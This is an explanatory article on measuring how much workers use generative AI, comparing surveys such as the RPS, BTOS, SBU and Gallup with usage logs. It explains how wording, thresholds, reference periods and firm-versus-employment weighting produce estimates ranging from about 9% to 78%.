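# Measuring how much workers use generative AI: surveys, usage logs and where they disagree

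## What counts as using generative AI at work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to an instruction, usually one typed in ordinary language. Workers use it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, as an assistant that completes lines of code, as a feature inside office software, or as an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own to reach a goal someone has set. Employers want to know what they get for their licences, statistical offices want to track the spread of the technology, and economists want to estimate its effect on wages and output. All of them need to know how much workers use it, but published estimates vary widely. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) reports estimates from 9% to 78% for the share of US businesses using AI in 2025.

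Figures on generative AI use come from two kinds of evidence, self-reports and usage logs. A self-report is what a person says about their own use, usually in a survey. A usage log, also called telemetry, is a record that a tool, browser or network makes automatically when someone uses it. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes self-report from "behavioral" evidence, such as interaction logs, clicks and accepted suggestions. Occasionally researchers get both for the same people. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 885 product managers completed a survey that asked how often they used generative AI in their work, and 731 of them also agreed to share their telemetry. More often a figure comes from only one source, and each has gaps. Respondents may forget their use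 or never notice it, and a log covers only activity within the product that keeps it.

### Frequency, breadth and depth

Frequency is how often a person uses generative AI in a given period, such as the number of days per week. Breadth is how many different tasks, or what share of their tasks, they use it for. Depth is how much of a task or of their working time involves the tool, including how much of the work they delegate to it.

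Use of generative AI varies in frequency, breadth and depth, and a worker can rank high on one and low on the others. A clerk who has a chatbot tidy the minutes of every morning's meeting uses it often, but only for one simple task. A lawyer who uses one on a single day each month to search, draft, translate and summarise has broad but infrequent use. An engineer who has an agent carry out a whole software migration twice a year has deep use, but it is infrequent and limited to one kind of task.

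Some real groups of workers also use generative AI narrowly, like the clerk. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, 49% of people in social welfare reported using generative AI, against 88% in technology. But social welfare staff reported high use for one task, managing meeting minutes, which a ranking of professions by overall rate would not show.

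Generative AI use tends to look smaller when measured by hours than by number of users. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 39.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but workers used it during only 6.3% of all work hours. Both numbers come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, these figures imply that the average user uses generative AI for roughly a sixth of their work hours.

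Studies use different vocabulary, which makes them harder to compare. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". By "shallow" they mean that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, which leaves open how much of the work it does for those who use it. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) use "breadth" for the number of weekly active users per employee, which is also a count of people. The three words are used here as defined above.

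### The choices behind a figure

Henseke (2026) writes in *From Exposure to Adoption* that researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of workers' use. Anyone building one must decide which tools, users and purposes count, what period to cover, how much use is enough to count, and which group of people to calculate the share from. Published reports often leave some of this out. Balayn and colleagues reviewed 111 documents from six AI developers and found that few documents included information on where or when people used the systems, and that more described potential use (61%) than actual use (51%).

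Surveys differ first in which tools they count. Bick and colleagues tell respondents that generative AI "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts" and name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The Census Bureau's definition for businesses, which Goldschlag reprints, adds code and names GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The bureau's household survey asks about AI in general and gives voice recognition as an example, so a manager whose only use of AI is dictating letters could reasonably answer yes to that survey and no to Bick and colleagues.

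Features built into other software are harder to classify, because people may use them without knowing it. In the *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, experts recommend that household surveys ask only about conscious use. The generative AI questions in Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026) begin with whether the respondent is aware of such tools. Agents raise a similar difficulty for logs. Microsoft has told administrators that it is moving agent activity from the usage report for its Copilot assistant to a separate report, so an employer who reads only the Copilot report will miss that activity.

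Estimates of generative AI use depend on whose use is counted and for what purpose. A survey of workers can reach people whatever tool they use. Chatterji and colleagues use records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, so they observe use only inside an employer's workspace, not through personal accounts or other subscription plans. Purpose matters about as much as whose use is counted. In the May 2026 RPS, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job, 55% of working-age adults used it outside work, and 62% used it for one or the other.

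The reference period is the time that a question or log covers. Someone who uses a chatbot on one day a month will appear in a 30-day count almost every time, but in a seven-day count only about one time in four. Microsoft's Copilot report lets administrators choose a period of 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. The shortest period would be a single day, under a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposal to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to account for 24 hours. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned start.

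A threshold is the least amount of use that makes someone a user. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter within one survey. In March 2026, 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the last week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. That means about 39% of all workers had used it in the last week, and about 13% had used it every day that week.

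An adoption rate also depends on the group in its denominator, which can be workers, firms, or people who do a given task. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of US businesses between December 2025 and May 2026, well below the 55% reported for workers. The business figure gives a firm of three people the same weight as a firm of three thousand, and the two surveys also differ in their questions and respondents. The denominator matters even among workers. Bick and colleagues find that 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use generative AI at work, counting anyone who uses it for at least one task. The highest rate for any single task, reading documents to gather technical information, is 61.3% of the people who do it.

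### One week, five scores

An invented example illustrates these choices. A worker works 40 hours over five days and has a licence for Microsoft's Copilot, paid for by the employer. On Monday the worker spends ten minutes having Copilot's chatbot rewrite three emails. On Wednesday the worker receives a meeting summary that the software wrote without anyone in the meeting asking for it. On Thursday the worker spends two minutes asking a different chatbot a work question through a personal account. That evening the worker spends five minutes instructing an agent that the employer provides, then goes home while it sorts records for nine hours. The token figures in the table are also invented. A token is the unit of text used to count and bill model use, roughly a short word or part of one.

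| Event | Any use | Daily use | Hours assisted | Active user of the licence | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: three emails | Counts | One day | 10 minutes | Counts | 600 |
| Wednesday: automatic summary | Counts if the worker noticed | One day, if noticed | None | Probably not | 500 |
| Thursday: personal account | Counts | One day | 2 minutes | Absent | 400, in another company's log |
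| Thursday night: agent | Counts | Same day, perhaps Friday too | 5 minutes | In a separate report | 300,000 |
| **The week** | **Yes** | **No** | **1.25%** | **Yes** | **301,100 in the employer's records** |

A worker who used generative AI on Monday but not at all on Tuesday would pass the easiest test, which is any use. The same worker would not count as a daily user, even under a generous definition of use. A one-day diary could record the worker as a user or a non-user, depending on the day it covered.

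Hours assisted is the share of all working hours in which generative AI was in use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask on how many workdays last week the respondent used it (one, more than one, or every workday) and how long they spent "actively using" it on those days (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four). The two answers give a lower and an upper bound on weekly use, and they take the midpoint. Our worker ticks "more than one" day, which means two to four in a five-day week, and "less than 15 minutes". The bounds are therefore zero and 60 minutes, and the midpoint is 30 minutes, or 1.25% of 40 hours. The worker's true active time was 17 minutes, about 0.7%.

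If the worker counts the agent's nine hours as time spent using AI and ticks "more than four hours", the estimate ranges from 8 hours (two days at four hours) to 32 hours (four full days). The midpoint is 20 hours, or half the working week. The word "actively" should prevent that answer, but it is little help to someone who glances at an agent every so often while doing something else.

The licence report counts the worker as active only because they used Copilot to rewrite emails on Monday. Microsoft counts a licensed employee as active if they tried a "user-initiated" Copilot feature in the chosen period, and its report on Copilot Chat sets the threshold at one submitted prompt. If the worker had rewritten the emails by hand, the seven-day report would probably show the licence as unused, even though generative AI had summarised a meeting, answered a question and run overnight that week.

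Counting tokens reverses the weights. The agent accounts for more than 99% of the total, and the emails, which were the only use counted in the licence report, account for almost none of it. A colleague who spends half an hour with a chatbot every day might generate 20,000 tokens in the week. That colleague is a daily user, and by the same midpoint method 7.8% of their hours are assisted, about six times our worker's share. But our worker generates fifteen times as many tokens. Which of the two appears to rely more on AI therefore depends on the measure their employer uses.

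### O*NET, the shared list of tasks

None of the five scores touches breadth, because counting tasks requires a list of tasks. Many researchers take theirs from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work that people in them do. It has several levels of detail. Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Working with AI* (2025), count about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks, each task specific to a job. Above the tasks sit detailed work activities, which can apply to many jobs. Bick and colleagues count 2,040 of these, grouped into 332 intermediate activities, 37 general ones and 9 broad ones. (Tomlinson and colleagues give 41 for the general level.)

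*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) places the task "Compile financial data to prepare quarterly budget reports" under the detailed activity "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets", which in turn belongs to the general activity "Documenting/Recording Information". A task can link to several detailed activities. In O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file, which links the levels of activity, each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to exactly one general activity.

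A survey can't ask each respondent about 2,040 activities, so Bick and colleagues first ask for the person's occupation, then show the ten detailed activities that O*NET rates as most important in it. Respondents mark the ones they perform, 4.7 on average, and those who use generative AI mark the ones it regularly helps with. For a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, the research organisation Epoch AI instead picked common knowledge-work activities from O*NET. O*NET activities can also be used to categorise logged conversations. A chat classifier is a language model that reads these conversations and assigns each to a category. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) used one to sort workplace Copilot conversations into the 332 intermediate activities.

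Surveys and logs can therefore describe work in the same terms if they use the same level of detail. A person who uses a chatbot for two detailed activities under one general heading has a breadth of two at the detailed level and one at the general level. The level also affects adoption rates, because if help with any one detailed activity makes someone a user for the whole heading, broader headings have more users even when nobody works differently.

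### Random error and bias

Answers can be wrong even when every definition is fixed. If a hundred people all had the invented worker's week, with generative AI in use on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, random error would lead some to report two days and some four, but the average would be near three. If none of them realised that software wrote Wednesday's summary, their answers would all be biased downwards. The average would be near two, and asking ten thousand people would not bring it any closer to three.

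Random error can be large in published estimates for small groups. Among US workers in farming, fishing and forestry, Bick and colleagues put the share of work hours assisted by generative AI at 12.9%, 1.1%, 7.9%, 1.1% and 4.9% in the five quarters up to the second quarter of 2026. The survey probably reaches few such workers, so a handful of heavy users can swing the estimate, since farm work surely did not change that fast. In production jobs, the figure stayed between 3.2% and 5.7% over the same period.

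Random mistakes in survey answers do not always cancel out. Suppose that 10% of a group use generative AI and that 5% of both users and non-users tick the wrong box. Then 9.5% of the group will correctly report using it and 4.5% will wrongly report using it, for a total of 14%. The estimate is too high because non-users far outnumber users, so more of them answer wrongly. Random error also weakens the correlation between any two measures, so a weak match between people's reports and their logs does not prove that anyone exaggerated.

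A gap in a survey figure is a bias only if the figure was meant to cover what is missing. Bick and colleagues expect their respondents to overlook some automatic features, so they treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. The ITU's experts, however, want household surveys to measure conscious use. For that purpose, leaving out unnoticed use is not an error, and the May 2026 figure, in which 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, may be close to right.

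## Why do surveys give such different shares of AI users?

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares three estimates from late 2025 and tries to explain why they differ. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau sends to businesses in two-week rounds, found that 18% of US firms used AI. The RPS, which surveys individuals, found that 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly survey of senior executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that 78% of the US workforce worked for firms that used AI. The SBU also has a separate figure for large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

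| Estimate | Survey | A share of what | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | BTOS, December 2025 | Firms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| 41% | RPS, November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for the respondent's own job |
| 54% | SBU, November 2025 | The workforce, grouped by employer | Text generation with large language models at the firm |
| 78% | SBU, November 2025 | The workforce, grouped by employer | Any of seven kinds of AI at the firm |

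Estimates of AI use were already far apart in mid-2024. According to Allen, *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed 16 surveys and found rates from about 5% to 40%. The review found that surveys of firms covered that whole range, while surveys of workers ran from 20% to 40%.

### What the question asks about

The BTOS gives the clearest evidence on the effect of wording, because the Census Bureau changed its question and little else in the survey. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and sends each one the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Until October 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could correctly have answered no to the old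 question and yes to the new one.

After the change, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The new wording almost certainly caused the jump, as the share had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the whole year to September 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau had paused the survey for six weeks, but its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* confirms that methods and weights were the same when collection resumed on 17 November. The bureau also added temporary extra questions about AI that month, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Those questions ended in February 2026, but the bureau still found rates of 17% to 20% up to May.

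The jump varied across the five large industries Allen examines. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, which implies a starting point of roughly 23%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, from an implied starting point of roughly 5%. A likely reason is that a consultancy sells documents and analysis, so text written with AI already counted as production, while a factory that used AI in its sales office had no production use to report. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses with AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and that production is among the least common uses.

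The old wording also made US firms seem to lag behind European ones, although surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that asks firms in 32 countries whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, for any business purpose. Firms that use AI also report what they use it for. The St. Louis Fed economists found that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is, on average, five times the share using it for production. About 7% of US firms used AI for production in early 2025, compared with an EU average of about 4%.

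The economists then used the European pattern to predict what US firms would report if asked about using AI for any purpose. They predicted 34%, twice the 17% that the new BTOS question found. Applied to the October 2025 rate of 10%, the same method predicts 45%, which is even further off. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but dropping those firms from the US data makes little difference. The economists suspect that the list matters. A manager who reads "speech recognition" may remember the software that transcribes customers' calls, and a single general question is less likely to remind them. The fivefold ratio also may not hold in the United States. Wording clearly lowered the old US figure, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole difference from Europe.

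Workers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2024, interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey asked about 36,600 people in 35 countries whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". They gave ChatGPT and four other products as examples and accepted only yes or no. Henseke reports that 12% said yes. A telephone survey of EU workers in 2024 and 2025, which Henseke also cites, found 30%, but it asked about "AI-powered tools" and counted anyone who had used one at least once in 12 months. The first survey's question didn't specify a time period or a minimum amount of use, so two people who each tried ChatGPT twice last winter may answer it differently.

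Henseke checks the 12% against Eurostat's survey of firms. Among employees of comparable EU firms, 13.8% used AI, and 13.5% of such firms reported using it. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of employees who use AI need not equal the share of firms that do. Henseke's comparison across 303 combinations of country and industry is more convincing. The two measures have a correlation of 0.86, so they largely agree on where AI use is high and where it is low, but the correlation doesn't show how high it is.

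### Counting firms or counting their employees

A firm-weighted rate of AI use counts every firm once, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff. Most US firms are small, but most US employees work for large ones, which are more likely to use AI. The employment-weighted rate is therefore usually higher, even when both rates are calculated from the same survey answers. The table below combines the size distribution of US firms from Allen with invented adoption rates.

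| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Invented adoption rate | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 30% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 40% | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 60% | 0.5 | 33.7 |
| **All firms** | | | | **18.1%** | **44.4%** |

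Each entry in the last two columns is a share of firms or employees multiplied by the adoption rate. The largest firms add half a percentage point to the total for firms and about 34 points to the total for employees. So "18% of firms use AI" and "44% of employees work for firms that use AI" can both be true of the same economy.

Allen thinks that firm size explains a considerable share of the gap between the BTOS and the SBU, but that share appears smaller in the BTOS's own data. When Bonney and colleagues weight the BTOS answers by employment, the rate rises from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS figure and the SBU's 78%. The effect is smaller than in the invented example because fewer large firms report using AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. Weighting by firm size therefore couldn't raise the BTOS figure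 to 78%, since even a sample of only large firms would give 37%.

Much of the remaining gap comes from what the SBU counts as AI. Its list of seven technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, so a warehouse that uses robots but no chatbots counts as an AI user. Counting only text generation lowers the SBU figure from 78% to 54%. The nearest BTOS equivalent comes from its temporary questions about workers' use of generative AI. Bonney and colleagues found such use in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. With roughly the same weighting and technology, the two surveys differ by 13 percentage points.

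Those 13 points may reflect differences in who takes part. During the months of the temporary questions, only about 10% of the businesses that the bureau approached answered, or about 117,000. The SBU had 1,032 responses in November 2025, from executives who had agreed to take part every month. The businesses in either group could differ from those that never reply, and weighting by size does not correct for that.

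An employment-weighted rate measures the share of employees whose firms use AI, but it is easily mistaken for the share of workers who use AI themselves. If a company of 1,000 people uses AI in one department of 20, the rate counts all 1,000. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* gave the "employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work" as 11%. That number came from the old wording of the BTOS, which asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In the RPS that month, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their own jobs.

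### How often someone must use it

The headline shares of AI users in three 2026 surveys of US workers were 28%, 29% and 45%. The 28% and 45% figures are compatible because they describe different frequencies of use, but the 28% and 29% figures conflict even though they are nearly the same.

The 28% comes from Gallup, which surveyed 23,717 employed adults between 4 and 19 February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Gallup asked how often they used AI in their role and offered seven options, listed in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). They range from daily to never, and the next option below "a few times a week" is "a few times a month". Daily users made up 13% of workers. Adding those who used it a few times a week gives 28%, and counting everyone who used it at least a few times a year gives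 50%.

A survey by the broadcaster CNBC and the survey company SurveyMonkey found that 29% of workers use AI every day. SurveyMonkey (2026) reports that 21% use it several times a day, 8% once a day, 34% a few times a week or less often, and 37% never. The survey polled 1,686 US workers and students in July, according to Quasa's *Survey* (2026).

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Northeastern University, found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least once a month. The figure comes from an online survey of 20,275 workers conducted between June and August. Another 10% had tried AI only once or twice, and counting them as users would have raised the share to 55%.

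The next table compares these results with those from the RPS and the Census Bureau's household survey, which asked about 11 job tasks. All percentages are shares of workers. The RPS covers only generative AI, while the others ask about AI in general.

| Survey | Daily | Weekly | Widest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS, November 2025 | 12%, every day last week | 35%, at least once last week | 41%, use it for their job |
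| Gallup, February 2026 | 13% | 28%, a few times a week or more | 50%, a few times a year or more |
| Census household survey, March 2026 | 13%, every day last week | 39%, at least one day last week | 55%, for any of 11 tasks |
| CNBC and SurveyMonkey, July 2026 | 29% | Not reported | 63%, any use |
| Northeastern, June to August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 45% monthly, 55% with those who tried it once or twice |

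Northeastern's 45% for monthly use is consistent with Gallup's figures. It falls between the share who use AI at least a few times a week (28%) and the share who use it at least a few times a year (50%), as monthly use should. Northeastern's later survey date may have raised its figure slightly, since the share using AI at least a few times a year grew by four points in a single quarter in Gallup's surveys.

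The answer options also explain why Gallup's weekly figure of 28% is well below the Census Bureau's 39%. The bureau counts anyone who used AI on at least one day in the last week, including a worker who uses a chatbot only on Mondays. Gallup has no option for once a week, so the same worker would choose "a few times a month" and be left out of its weekly figure. The bureau's list of 11 tasks may also remind people of uses that a general question would not bring to mind.

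Two other polls that measured roughly the same frequency of use support Gallup's figure. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), based on a survey with the polling company Ipsos, reports that three in ten workers use AI at least weekly. A separate study by Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future, described in Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026), found that 28% used AI at least weekly, while 54% said they had not used it at work.

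Differences in wording do not explain SurveyMonkey's 29%. Daily use has much the same meaning in every survey in the "Daily" column, and the other three found 12% or 13%. SurveyMonkey asked about people's habits and the Census Bureau asked about last week, but Gallup also asked about habits and found 13%. Growth is also an unlikely explanation. Daily use in the RPS rose by 2.9 points over the year to November 2025, so a rise of 16 points between February and July 2026 would have been much faster growth. In a random sample of 1,686 people, chance would usually shift the result by no more than about two points.

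That leaves the sample as the most likely cause. More of SurveyMonkey's respondents than Gallup's say they use AI daily, and more say they use it at all. A sample with too many office workers, or too many people who are comfortable with online tools, would produce this pattern. Northeastern's survey could have a similar problem because its online sample was not drawn at random. Lazer and colleagues used quotas and weights to match the population on age, gender, race, education and type of area, but these do not correct for having too many people who like technology. A larger sample would not remove such a bias either.

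A daily figure can also look high because it is a share of AI users rather than of all workers. Allen cites a survey from December 2025 in which 33% of workers who used generative AI did so every day. If about 41% of workers used it, as in the RPS, daily users made up between 13% and 14% of all workers, in line with the figures from Gallup and the Census Bureau.

### What executives can know

The SBU is based on the idea that senior executives know best what their firms do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined it with similar surveys in the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms across the four countries used AI. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone, checks who they are and does not pay them. About 70% are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. This recruitment method matters because paid online surveys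 of rare groups attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in one study that Yotzov and colleagues cite.

Checking identities ensures that the right person answers, but that person may still not know the answer. An executive can say that a firm uses AI after learning of just one use, such as a contract for Copilot licences or a chatbot on the company's website, but would need to know whether each employee uses AI to say how many do. Executives' own experience with AI is also limited. More than two thirds of the executives in the four countries use it in a typical week, but average use is only 1.5 hours.

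The choice of respondent can affect a survey's results as much as the choice of question. In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey in late 2024, executives estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they used it that much. The employees' answers were self-reports, so the gap does not prove that the executives were wrong by a factor of three.

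In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of businesses in the BTOS answered that they did not know whether they used AI. Businesses that confidently answer no while their staff use AI through personal accounts are a bigger problem. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread informal use in German workplaces, alongside the use that employers have formally introduced. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives in the SBU already report high adoption. That argument is reasonable for the SBU but less convincing for the BTOS, whose respondents report much lower adoption.

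Comparing the BTOS with the RPS gives some reason to think that businesses miss some of their workers' use. If 41% of workers use generative AI, as the RPS estimates, then firms with at least one user must employ more than 41% of workers, unless everyone at those firms uses it. But in the BTOS, firms that reported any use by their workers accounted for only 41% of employment. Either the RPS figure is too high or some businesses do not know that their workers use generative AI. The comparison is rough because the BTOS, unlike the RPS, leaves out farms and the self-employed without staff.

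Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the SBU as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI at work. Using the SBU this way assumes that workers get access through their employer. Bonney and colleagues found that some firms have adopted AI though none of their workers use it, and that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it. An employee with a personal ChatGPT account at such a firm has access to AI at work, but the SBU's 78% would not include that person.

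## How do surveys measure hours and tasks, beyond yes or no?

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) surveys workers rather than their employers, so it can count an employee with a personal ChatGPT account. It also asks users how many days they used generative AI, for how long, and for which tasks.

### Who answers the survey

The survey company Qualtrics runs the RPS online for Bick and colleagues, with about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64 in each round. Respondents come from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up online to take surveys for rewards, which are roughly $1.65 to $2.75 per person for this survey. The panel is not a random sample, so Qualtrics sends invitations to meet quotas for sex, age, race, education, income, region and other characteristics. It drops anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or will not promise to give their best answers. Staff then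 remove replies that look suspicious.

The economists weight the responses to correct the remaining differences between the respondents and the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey behind the US unemployment rate. In the four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, 31.1% of RPS respondents had no education beyond high school, against 36.3% in the CPS. If that were the only mismatch, each of these respondents would count as about 1.17 people. Because there are many mismatches, the economists use raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the CPS on all of them, including employment and occupation.

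The RPS copies many of its questions from the CPS, so the economists can also compare answers not used to build the weights. The two surveys show a similar spread of industries and earnings, although earnings near the top are somewhat higher in the RPS. For occupations, the correlation between the surveys is 0.85 before weighting and 1.00 afterwards, but the second figure is less informative because the weights force it.

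None of this rules out the bias suspected in the SurveyMonkey and Northeastern samples, that people who take online surveys use AI more than others of the same age, education and occupation. Testing for this requires an outside figure on AI use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses one from the Pew Research Center, which draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of adults under 65 told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT. In the RPS, 29% reported using it in August and November of that year.

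The economists also asked their questions of a second online panel in December 2024. Almost the same share of workers used generative AI for their job (27.1%, against 26.5% in the RPS), but fewer used it every workday (6.6%, against 9.0%). Agreement between two online panels is weak evidence that either represents the country, since both could attract the same kind of person. The RPS's daily figure for late 2025 is more reassuring because it is within about a percentage point of what Gallup and the Census Bureau found a few months later.

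The order of the questions mattered more than the choice of panel. Until August 2025 the survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. The appendix to the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* describes an experiment that kept this order for a randomly chosen half of respondents and asked the other half about use straight away. Non-users in the second group could say they didn't use generative AI because they had never heard of it. In the first group 79.6% had heard of it, compared with 88.4% in the second. Some people in the first group may have guessed that saying no would shorten the survey.

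Among people who had heard of it, the two groups used it at similar rates, so the old order had hidden users as well as non-users. The economists therefore reweighted their 2024 data, which raised the estimates of use by five to six percentage points. Without the correction, growth since 2024 would look faster than it was. The correction also raised the share of people using ChatGPT in late 2024 to 32%, which is five points from Pew's figure and a looser match than before. The spread of ChatGPT in the months between the two surveys may explain the gap.

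### From days and minutes to a share of hours

The first question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", has no reference period. The economists modelled it on a question about computers that first appeared in the CPS in 1984. People who say yes are then asked how many days they used it last week and how much time they used it per day, and these answers are used to estimate hours assisted. Those who did not use it last week answer about the last four weeks instead. Both questions offer ranges to choose from, since few people could give an exact number of minutes.

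Each pair of answers therefore gives a range. Bick and colleagues use the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour on each of those days. That person used it for between half an hour (two days of 15 minutes) and four hours (four days of one hour), or 1.3% to 10% of the week. The next table gives the range for every pair of answers for the same 40-hour week, with the midpoint in brackets. The last band is capped at a full eight-hour day.

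| Days used last week | Under 15 minutes a day | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0–0.6% (0.3%) | 0.6–2.5% (1.6%) | 2.5–10% (6.3%) | 10–20% (15%) |
| More than one | 0–2.5% (1.3%) | 1.3–10% (5.6%) | 5–40% (22.5%) | 20–80% (50%) |
| Every workday | 0–3.1% (1.6%) | 3.1–12.5% (7.8%) | 12.5–50% (31.3%) | 50–100% (75%) |

Among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, the ranges averaged 6.0% to 24.9% of work hours in November 2024. These users made up 21.7% of workers before the correction. With everyone else counted as zero, the range for all work hours was 1.3% to 5.4%. The business news site CFO Dive reported an earlier estimate of 0.5% to 3.5%, which the economists called "highly speculative". After the correction, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1% to 7%.

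The width of these ranges comes from the answer bands, not from sampling error, so surveying more people with the same answer options would not narrow them. Narrower bands would, provided that people could choose between them accurately.

The published series reports only the midpoint, and a small group of heavy users has a large effect on it. If everyone works 40 hours over five days, the corrected answers from November 2024 give a range of about 1.9% to 6.4% and a midpoint of 4.2%, close to the published 4.1%. Daily users, who were 9% of workers, account for about 70% of that midpoint. Those who said they used generative AI for more than four hours every workday account for more than a third, though they were only about 2% of workers, or perhaps 75 of the 3,700 employed people in the sample. If half of them had overstated their time and belonged in the one-to-four-hour band, the estimate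 would fall from 4.2% to about 3.7%. The second panel's lower share of daily users therefore matters, even though the two panels agreed on the share of workers who use generative AI at all.

Assuming that users fall at the midpoint of their band probably overstates hours. In November 2024, 43% of users chose 15 minutes to an hour a day and 29% chose one to four hours, although the second band is four times as wide. The number of users evidently drops quickly as daily use increases, so people in the second band are more likely to be near one hour than near its midpoint of two and a half hours.

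### What the series shows

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026 and that it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. The corrected adoption rate was 33.3% in August 2024. It fell to 31.0% that November and then rose every quarter, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

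Almost all the growth in hours assisted by generative AI has come from new users. Dividing hours assisted by the adoption rate suggests that generative AI assisted about 13% of the average user's hours in November 2024 and 14% in May 2026. Bick and colleagues likewise find that the average user's weekly hours with generative AI at work have been flat. The FRED Blog concludes from the series that existing users are relying on generative AI more, but the evidence for that is thin.

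Random error affects estimates for larger occupations as well as for farm work. For business and finance jobs, Bick and colleagues report that the share of hours assisted by generative AI fell from 4.7% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.4% in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.2% a quarter later. The later rise, to 8.4% in the second quarter of 2026, is more believable because it was large and sustained.

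The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without generative AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming express these saved hours as a share of all work hours, again counting non-users as zero. That share rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% by May 2026.

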